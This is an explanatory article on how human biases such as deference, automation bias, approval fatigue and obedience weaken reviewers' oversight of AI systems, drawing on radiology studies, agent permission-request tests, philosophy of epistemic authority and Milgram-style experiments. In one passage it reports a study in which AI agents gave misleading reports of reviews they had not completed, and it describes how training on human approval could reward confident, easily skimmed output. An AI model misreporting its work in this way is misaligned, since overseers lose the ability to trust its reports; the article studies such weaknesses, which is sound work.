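# How human biases limit the oversight of AI: authority, groupthink and the difficulty of judging expert machines

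## What overseeing an AI asks of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person, called the overseer or reviewer, monitor an AI system, catch and correct its errors, and stop it if necessary. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, companies promise it to their customers, and developers use human judgement to train new systems. Psychologists have known for decades that such judgement goes wrong in predictable ways. People defer to authorities, stop watching machines that usually work, favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and go along with their group. Researchers want to know how much these tendencies weaken oversight, especially when the system is more expert than the person checking it.

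A radiologist who reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, may work with an AI tool that has already checked each image and marked any suspicious area. The radiologist sees the same image, has years of training and can overrule the tool, so conditions for oversight are rarely better. Yet AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report for radiologists, describes an experiment in which median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader catches) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared an image. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so part of the failure came before they weighed any evidence. False alarms did less harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that radiologists coped well with them, but warned that a clean AI reading may be the riskiest case because it can suppress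 the normal search of the image.

### Three jobs for the overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms rarer or milder, so having a reviewer present is not enough. An overseer needs enough understanding to see when to step in and enough power to do so. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the term more narrowly, separating oversight from control, and complain that policy debates confuse the two. The AI Act's list of what an overseer must be able to do covers both, from watching for anomalies to overriding the system.

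The radiologist's job is to check advice. The AI offers a reading, and a person who can examine the same evidence makes the decision.

Overseeing an AI agent can mean approving its actions before they happen, often in the middle of other work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and it may ask permission before a risky step. The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests, although they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace the text of one permission request with a clearly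 dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. These testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The decline over a session is harder to explain by the artificial setting. It fits what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), where users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

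The last job is to rate outputs for use in training. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. A bad choice has no immediate effect, but a mistake that many raters share can end up in everything the model later produces, whereas a misread mammogram harms one patient. In practice the jobs overlap. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an agent is also its overseer, and that developers can use that person's clicks in training.

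### Bias, deference and reliance

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgement from what the evidence supports. Because biases are systematic, reviewers may share them, and adding reviewers then helps much less than it does with random mistakes, which a second reviewer will often catch. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1972, and it has had critics ever since. The main one, Gerd Gigerenzer, argues that many supposed biases are rules of thumb that serve people well in ordinary conditions.

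Deference means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, without checking the reasons. It is not in itself a bias, since patients would do worse if they didn't defer to doctors, as would passengers who didn't defer to pilots. It becomes a problem in an overseer, whose value lies in having an independent view. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an example from a simulation in which doctors in specialist training classified breast images and separately chose how to manage each patient. When they had classified an image correctly but the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time.

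Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. A reviewer can reduce one by increasing the other, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose an AI classifies 100 scans as normal or abnormal and gets 95 right. A reviewer who accepts everything scores 95% and catches none of the five errors. A second reviewer overrules the AI ten times, rightly in four cases and wrongly in six. That reviewer scores 93% but catches four of the five errors. The hospital's choice between them should depend on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a needless biopsy.

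Experience reduces over-reliance on AI but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated, so these figures measure how readers respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not the error rate at any hospital.

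Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a radiologist is well calibrated, nine in ten of the readings they call 90% certain are correct. An overseer's calibration matters because overseers rely on their confidence to decide when to check again. The AI's calibration matters too, because a stated certainty of 90% helps the overseer only if the answers given with that certainty are right 90% of the time.

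Trust is an attitude towards a system under uncertainty, while reliance is a choice about what to do with its output. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Either can occur without the other. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's accuracy, and one called it "terrible at math", but they relied on it anyway because it was available at two in the morning and asking it carried no social risk. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's advice was 0.425, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). An employer who asks reviewers how sceptical they feel will therefore learn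 rather little about whether they catch errors.

Studies should therefore measure whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, rather than attitude or bare agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, favour this stricter standard. They found 22 studies that measured it objectively, and 20 of those used novices, so much of the laboratory evidence comes from people who know less about the task than a professional overseer would.

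### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about human oversight runs as follows:

1. Many safeguards depend on a person noticing when an AI is wrong.
2. Where the AI knows more than the person, the person must judge by indirect signs.
3. Human biases make those signs pull approval away from correctness.
4. Training on human approval can widen the gap.
5. So human approval is weak evidence of correctness exactly where it is most needed.

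The first premise describes how companies and lawmakers have arranged oversight. When OpenAI announced its agent, it told users "you're always in control" because the system asks before it takes consequential actions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes the line as a way of making the user responsible for safety. One objection is that a machine may be better at noticing danger. Anthropic's automated check did better than the company's human testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

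Evidence for the second premise comes from GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, reports that human experts score roughly 65% on it and the leading model of 2026 roughly 94%. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in about nine out of ten cases where exactly one of them was right. An expert's own answer is therefore no longer much of a test of the model's. That leaves signs such as fluent prose, a list of citations or a clean run of software tests, all of which Mitchell and colleagues found in studies of how people judge AI output. However, many answers are far easier to check than to produce, so a person who could not have found a solution may still be able to verify it directly.

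The third premise is psychological. Indirect signs would do little harm if people gave each one the weight it deserved, but they may give too much to confidence, to the first answer they see, or to the fact that an answer came from a computer (automation bias). *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports evidence on the other side. Second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when a mistaken first opinion came from an AI rather than a human.

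Mitchell and colleagues explain the fourth premise with a potential feedback loop, which they have not measured. A tired overseer approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, developers count the approval as a success, and further training produces more summaries like it, which make careful review even less likely. Developers could break the loop by checking approvals against independent measures of correctness before training on them.

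Approval is evidence that an output is good only to the extent that reviewers approve good outputs more often than bad ones. Anthropic's users approve 97% of ordinary requests, nearly all of them presumably safe, and its testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. The ratio is about 1.12, so an approval raises the odds that a request is safe by only about 12%. A refusal is stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of danger by about 4.5. These values are rough because the two percentages come from different groups of people. One objection is that a reviewer's approval is seldom the only check, since auditors, developers and compliance staff may catch what the first reviewer let through.

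The argument depends mostly on premises three and four, which are both empirical. Someone could accept the first two and still think that people read the indirect signs well enough.

### Human attention in 2026

Until recently, an overseer who doubted an AI's work could read all of it. That is becoming impossible, and the best-documented case is the AI company Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. They found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

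*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the report, gives the figures by department. A week of agent output would take one person 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which puts an engineer's weekly agent output at more than six million words. Nobody needs to read every word to oversee an agent well, and Anthropic's staff use AI far more heavily than most. But a reviewer who reads only a fraction has to choose which fraction from the same indirect signs as before.

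*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of session time. This creates pressure to let agents proceed without asking. The pay needed to keep a reviewer alert adds to that pressure because it rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

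In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions of its programming agent on individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, such as before changes to the systems that run a live service.

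## Judging an expert whose work you cannot check

People asked how to judge experts long before they asked how to judge AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a person without the relevant knowledge can tell which expert to believe. He calls this the novice-expert problem and traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Some philosophers say that a novice who has found a good expert should stop weighing the matter and accept what the expert says, which may be sound advice for a patient but bad advice for an overseer.

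### Relying on other people's evidence

Most of what an educated person believes rests on evidence that somebody else has. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives everyday examples, such as the belief that smoking causes lung cancer or that a car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. Hardwig argues that such beliefs are rational if the layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to hold them. The layperson need not have the expert's evidence, or even be able to understand it, but does need evidence that the expert has carried out the inquiry the question requires.

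Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. The teams then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any single member.

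Hardwig argues that laypeople may raise objections, but only experts can judge whether those objections are any good, so a rational layperson will sometimes defer even though their objection still seems right to them. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer mainly when the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues.

This account fits AI less well. Hardwig says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the necessary evidence, but when nobody has checked an AI's answer, the chain ends at the machine. The overseer also needs a reason to believe that the inquiry took place, and with an AI agent that reason is often the agent's own report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared such reports with records of what the agents had read. In 1,200 runs with six models, half the agents had to delegate substantial parts of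 the work to other AI agents, called subagents, and half had to work alone. Using subagents increased the amount of material read, but reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. A log of the files an agent opened is therefore better evidence of its inquiry than its summary.

### Letting an authority replace your own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) takes the more radical view that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons rather than simply adding to them. She calls this pre-emption. The person still has those reasons but no longer weighs them, much as a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without considering how late it is or how large the fine would be. Pre-emption is justified when the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working the matter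 out alone. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in which Zagzebski developed this view, Baril points out that thermometers and satellite navigation also count as authorities, so an accurate AI could presumably qualify.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the Track Record Argument. Suppose you are wrong more often than the authority on some kind of question. If you form your own opinion first and then give the authority's answer extra weight, you will still sometimes overrule the authority. You will make mistakes at its rate when you follow it, but at your own higher rate when you overrule it. If you have no other relevant information, you can match the authority's accuracy only by always deferring.

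Zagzebski supports this with guessing experiments. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

Someone reviewing an AI's answers can add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. The reviewer catches 20 of the 50 errors (40%) and wrongly rejects 95 of the correct answers (10%). If the reviewer fixes every error caught but replaces every rejected correct answer with a wrong one, 30 of the AI's errors remain and the reviewer adds 95. The total is 125 errors, compared with 50 if the reviewer had accepted everything.

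Deference can therefore be rational even for someone with real skill at finding mistakes. This reviewer could catch all 50 errors and still do more harm than good by spoiling 95 right answers. At a catch rate of 40%, the reviewer must reject no more than about 2% of the correct answers to avoid making the results worse overall. The same reviewer would improve the results of any system that was right less than 80% of the time. With 700 right answers out of 1,000, the reviewer would fix 120 errors and add 70. So a person who usefully corrected one model may do damage when a better one replaces it, even if their skill hasn't changed.

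However, a reviewer who always defers catches none of the 50 errors. If a faulty update cut the AI's accuracy to 80%, all 200 errors would go through and the reviewer's decisions would look the same. The fallible reviewer's rejections would rise from 115 to 160, which might prompt someone to investigate.

Each rejection is also informative, because about 17% of the answers that the reviewer rejects are wrong, compared with about 3% of those accepted. The damage comes from replacing the AI's answer with the reviewer's. If a rejection instead sent the question to a specialist who always settled it correctly, only 30 errors would remain. An organisation can therefore want a reviewer to keep an independent opinion but not to decide the case.

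### Objections to pre-emption

Zagzebski's account has a further condition, which Baril gives as content-independence. A person's reason for adopting an authority's belief does not depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had believed something else, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. This conflicts with oversight, because a reviewer who treats an AI this way would have approved the opposite recommendation just as readily if the AI had made it.

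Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people with no way to reject outrageous claims. Suppose a churchgoer regards the pastor as a moral authority, and the pastor says that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything the churchgoer knows about men and women, the churchgoer has no basis for rejecting the claim. A defender can reply that an absurd claim is a reason to stop treating the speaker as an authority. But people can only recognise absurdity by continuing to use their own evidence, so the reply concedes much of Lackey's objection. Baril also finds passages in which Zagzebski seems to accept a more moderate position.

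Lackey's other objection is that a member of a closed community, such as a cult, may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will stand up to reflection, because the group has shaped the beliefs with which the member reflects. An overseer who learned a subject mainly from an AI could be in a milder version of this position, judging its answers by standards learned from its earlier answers.

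*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that pre-emption also gives bad results when the person and the authority already agree, particularly if they agree for the same reasons. Someone with a good reason for a belief would have to stop relying on that reason after learning that an expert shares the belief. In oversight, a reviewer would then lose the independent view that makes them useful.

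The dispute continues. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people might have towards those who know more, if they don't have to replace their own evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx distinguish operators who follow an automated system without looking at contrary evidence from those who have seen it and follow the system anyway. They call the second behaviour strong automation bias and describe it as deference to a system that the operator treats as a higher authority.

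This deference is very close to what Zagzebski recommends, so whether it counts as a bias depends on whether the system deserves the trust. Jovchevski and colleagues think it does not in these cases. They add that such deference interferes with operators' autonomy and with their duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. As systems become more reliable, the objection about misplaced trust weakens, but the one about duty remains. Anyone who relies on that duty has to explain why a patient should accept more errors so that a doctor can exercise judgement. One possible answer is that the doctor's judgement also protects later patients by showing when the system has begun to fail.

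### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig describes the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman thinks it need not be, because a novice who cannot judge the experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. In the standard case, the novice must choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An overseer can try each of these on an AI, but often has no rival answer to compare with the AI's.

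Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every point the other makes and the other never manages an answer, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing more. This sign is almost worthless with AI, because language models write quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong. Rebuttals are more informative, but a reviewer who reads only one AI's case for its own answer sees none, so some researchers have AI systems debate each other.

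How much agreement adds depends on how it came about. Suppose an expert, X, endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If X endorses a claim, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of nine. When another expert, Y, agrees with X, the odds change again by this ratio:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

If Y is just as reliable and judges independently, the ratio is nine, and the two endorsements together raise the odds 81-fold. If Y simply copies X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is one and Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows that Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y goes along with X 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on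 an illegitimate assumption.

An overseer who asks the same model twice, or asks a second model trained on much the same data, should not count the answers as two independent opinions. The answers are still worth comparing, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. An AI's closest equivalent is a benchmark score, its result on a fixed set of questions with known answers. A newly qualified doctor has passed examinations but has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A benchmark score may come with nothing comparable, so it is weaker evidence of how the system will handle work unlike the test.

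Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI earns no fee, but its developer wants people to keep using it, and training on human approval can favour answers that people like. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, who can test the argument. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice who asks another member for a second opinion will get the same bias. Developers could create the same problem by training their systems in similar ways.

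Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can often check it themselves, because many questions that only an expert can answer today will be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2001 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a car runs again after a mechanic repairs it. An expert who keeps getting such things right, when there are too many possible answers to guess from, must know something that the novice doesn't.

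An AI's track record is easier to check than a human expert's. Goldman points out that a juror has no opportunity to research the records of rival expert witnesses, whereas a hospital can test an AI on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. But the record covers only the version tested and the kinds of question that have been settled. It is little help with advice on pension policy, for example, where the results may take decades to appear and have many other causes. A record of 95% accuracy is a good reason to believe the AI's next answer, but it does not help the overseer find the 50 errors in every 1,000 answers.

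### Checking an answer and producing one

Finding those errors requires examining the answers themselves, which can be far easier than producing them. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can confirm the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. Checking is easy here because the test needs none of the skill used in the search and settles the whole question. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage in much harder mathematics.

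Much professional work has no such test. When a program passes its software tests, this shows only that it works in the cases someone thought to include. A contract may contain no false statement and still lack a clause the client needed, which a reader will notice only if they know what such contracts normally contain. To check a diagnosis, a doctor may have to examine the patient again, which takes about as much work as making the diagnosis. In general, one clear mistake is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but finding none proves little unless the reviewer would probably have found a mistake had there been one.

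People can fail to recognise the right answer even when it is among the options they are given. In late 2023, *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* tested experts in the relevant field and skilled people from other fields on doctoral-level, multiple-choice science questions. The non-experts did far worse than the experts, even though they could search the web.

When the test was released, experts were well placed to correct an AI on these questions. According to the World Economic Forum article, they scored 65%, while the strongest GPT-4 result was 39%. The hypothetical reviewer who catches 40% of errors and rejects 10% of right answers would have fixed 244 of the 2023 model's errors per 1,000 questions and added 39. With the leading model of 2026, which scores 94%, the same reviewer would fix 24 errors and add 94.

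### Twenty professionals and a data-science agent

In ordinary work, reviewers get no list of options and may have to discover what could be wrong. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked on such a task. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The task, taken from a real hiring assessment, gave them 30 minutes and the same AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their employer.

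The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent did this in a circular way. In an invented example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, then use hours and meetings to predict who the leavers are. Such a model has a measured accuracy of 90% or more, but that figure does not show whether it can predict who will really leave.

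Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model, and 11 of the models contained this circularity. None of those 11 participants noticed it, though the study classed four of them as experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided it. Asking the AI to check its own work did not help. One participant had agents criticise each other and another asked whether the result met all the requirements, but both finished the task without noticing the circularity.

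Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood their work less. Scores on a scale of how far the human stayed in charge had a correlation of −0.59 with completion and 0.73 with understanding. Ma and colleagues also report that heavier delegators were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for that is weaker. The nine people who began by pasting the instructions into the agent completed 82% of the task on average and scored 51% for validity. The five who first explored the data and broke the problem into parts completed 18% and scored 65%. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity, compared with 51% for those who did not, but this difference was not statistically significant.

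The loss of understanding is the firmer result. It matters for oversight because people who cannot explain a piece of work will struggle to correct it. Two designers handed in complete work and then scored zero on questions about it. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%, but expertise helped only when people used it. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who gave the whole job to subagents and ran out of time before looking at their work.

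Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the software under study. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the reported correlations were practically zero (−0.005). More than half caught most of the errors that were stated in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. A lack of specialist knowledge does not fully explain this, since participants could read both the figure and its mistaken interpretation.

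Ma and colleagues studied 20 people from one company, relied on participants' own ratings of their expertise, and describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants had half an hour for an assessment that job applicants had several days to complete, and more of them might have found the circularity with that much time. Within the half hour, though, confidence did not reliably indicate the quality of the work. Participants who began with more trust in the agent ended up more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Novices also rated their usual involvement about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than the involvement researchers observed during the task, perhaps partly because the task was unfamiliar.

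People may also need to keep producing work to stay good at checking it. In the World Economic Forum article's hypothetical example, a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and at some point loses the feel for what a draft has left out. The article includes no measurements of this effect. In Ma and colleagues' study, one of the two data scientists who recognised the circularity described a similar problem over a much shorter time. After letting AI build a whole process, this participant found it difficult to go back into it, and said that doing the exploration personally would have made it obvious where to look.

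## Deference to authority and to confident machines

Deference means believing what an authority says. A smoker who believes everything a doctor says about lung cancer is deferring to the doctor, even while continuing to smoke. A nurse who gives a drug on the same doctor's orders while thinking that the dose is wrong is obeying but not deferring. People often speak of both as respect for authority.

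Oversight needs different remedies for reviewers who merely obey and reviewers who believe the machine. A reviewer who obeys despite a doubt may voice it if given a clear right to refuse and protection from blame for using it. A stop button won't help a reviewer who believes the machine, because they have no doubt to act on. The most famous experiments on authority are about obedience, which limits what they can show about AI advice.

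### Milgram's shock experiments

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what looked like research on punishment and learning. Each volunteer played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock after every wrong answer, with the voltage rising in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers heard him scream, complain about his heart and eventually fall silent. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four set replies, starting with a request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

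The best-known result of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments is that 65% of volunteers (26 of 40) gave shocks all the way up to 450 volts, in the version that *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* calls the New Baseline. Milgram ran about two dozen versions, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 volunteers gave the maximum shock. Obedience depended on how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, and on how far the volunteer was from the experimenter and from the learner, among other things.

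In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment. For ethical reasons, he stopped it at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. At that point 70% of volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's New Baseline condition. About 79% of the people who passed this point in Milgram's experiment went on to the end, at 450 volts. If the same share of those ready to continue in Burger's study had done so, about 55% of all his volunteers would have reached 450 volts.

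The magazine The Psychologist reports that in Burger's replication, the more the experimenter's replies sounded like orders, the less they worked, and everyone who was told they had no choice refused to go on. That is odd if the volunteers were simply following orders. However, the experimenter told people they had no choice only after they had resisted the milder replies, so this reply may have failed because those volunteers were the most determined.

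### Why the volunteers carried on

An old criticism of Milgram's experiments is that many volunteers saw that the shocks were fake. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) re-examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed that they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

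Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram's shock experiments in the Scientific American article *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. In their reanalysis, volunteers overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and obedient and defiant volunteers reported very similar levels of belief. Those levels could still have differed slightly in most versions of the experiment. The volunteers' answers are open to question because Milgram asked for them afterwards, when anyone who had just gone to 450 volts had a motive to deny having believed in the shocks. But their obvious distress would be hard to explain if they thought the shocks were harmless. Disbelief may have inflated Milgram's obedience figures, but it is unlikely to account for them. Niemi and colleagues also count 20 replications from around the world, some much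 looser than others.

Other critics accept that people went along with the experimenter but deny that they did so blindly. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher make this case in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), drawing on their BBC Prison Study, which assigned men at random to be guards or prisoners. The men acted as a group only when they identified with it, rather than slipping automatically into their roles, and the prisoners' shared identity helped them overturn the guards' authority. Haslam and Reicher argue that people do what an authority asks because they identify with its cause, which for Milgram's volunteers was science. They call this engaged followership.

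*Shock Treatment* describes an early test of engaged followership. Observers read Milgram's descriptions of the versions of his experiment and estimated how far each would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where they expected more identification with the experimenter and lower where they expected more with the learner. But Milgram never measured identification, so the test relied on guesses made decades later.

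More direct tests have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told participants that an online task modelled on Milgram's would advance either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to follow harmful instructions further for neuroscience because it is the more typical science. Participants did so in the first two studies but not in the third.

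*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists some of the simpler explanations that other psychologists offer: people dislike openly defying an authority, the task took the volunteers by surprise, and it is hard to stop something once you have started.

### A machine that advises but cannot command

An AI that reads scans or drafts contracts gives no orders and cannot punish anyone. Few people feel embarrassed about disagreeing with software, so they feel little of the social pressure that comes with defying someone face to face. Milgram's 65% obedience rate is therefore not a good estimate of how many reviewers would approve a harmful AI recommendation.

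Other features of the experiments apply better to AI oversight. Milgram's volunteers raised the shocks in small steps, each only slightly worse than the last. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time is in a similar position, because after forty approvals the forty-first looks much like the rest. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, refusals fell over a session, which fits this explanation, although tiredness or boredom would produce the same pattern. Distance may matter too. Milgram's volunteers were less obedient when the learner was closer, and someone who reviews AI recommendations on loans or benefits seldom meets the applicants.

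If Haslam and Reicher are right, the reviewers most at risk may be those keenest on the project the AI serves, not the timid ones. This is a prediction from their theory, and Birney and colleagues' mixed results are a reason not to rely heavily on it.

Commands can also come from the reviewer's employer. If a company demands a written justification for every AI recommendation a reviewer rejects, but none for those the reviewer accepts, the reviewer may accept recommendations they disbelieve in obedience to the company. Some organisations give machines authority directly. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026) reports that people trust rule-enforcing robots more when they give clear explanations and apply the rules consistently. A robot could do both while enforcing a bad rule.

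### Following a robot in a fire

A robot that guides people out of a building falls somewhere between an adviser and a commander, because it gives instructions but cannot make anyone follow them. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues tested such a robot with 42 volunteers, most of them students. The robot, labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", led the volunteers to a conference room. On some runs it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. On others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

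The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through. Robinette told R&D World that 37 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

Robinette's team suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" in the rush of an emergency. But following it was less foolish than it sounds, because the smoke was in the corridor the volunteers had arrived by, and a robot built for evacuations might well know another way out. They had reason to doubt its navigation but no clear sign that its exit was dangerous. Volunteers began to question the robot when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. The few who still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture are the experiment's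 best evidence of over-reliance.

In 2026, an experiment at the University of California, Merced showed the danger much more plainly. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) summarises the result, and the Korean journalist Hong describes the set-up in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (2026). About 300 students entered a virtual copy of a real laboratory, accurate down to the red stapler on the desk. The researchers simulated a fire with the smell of smoke and the heat of a fan heater, and a shooting with recordings of screams and breaking glass.

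The guide robot had already taken two wrong turns and admitted both mistakes before it announced an emergency and told the students to follow it. Even so, 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. Of the students guided by a humanoid robot, 69% followed it, compared with 49% for a less human-looking one. When the robot lost power and stopped giving guidance, every participant went straight to safety. The students could evidently find a safe place and took the scene seriously enough to look for one, so those who went towards the danger did so because of the robot's guidance.

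But they also knew that virtual fire could not burn them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* points out that researchers have rarely compared people's behaviour in virtual reality with their behaviour in real emergencies. Some students may also have assumed that the experimenters wanted them to follow the guide. The result would then partly reflect their willingness to cooperate with scientists, as Haslam and Reicher think Milgram's did.

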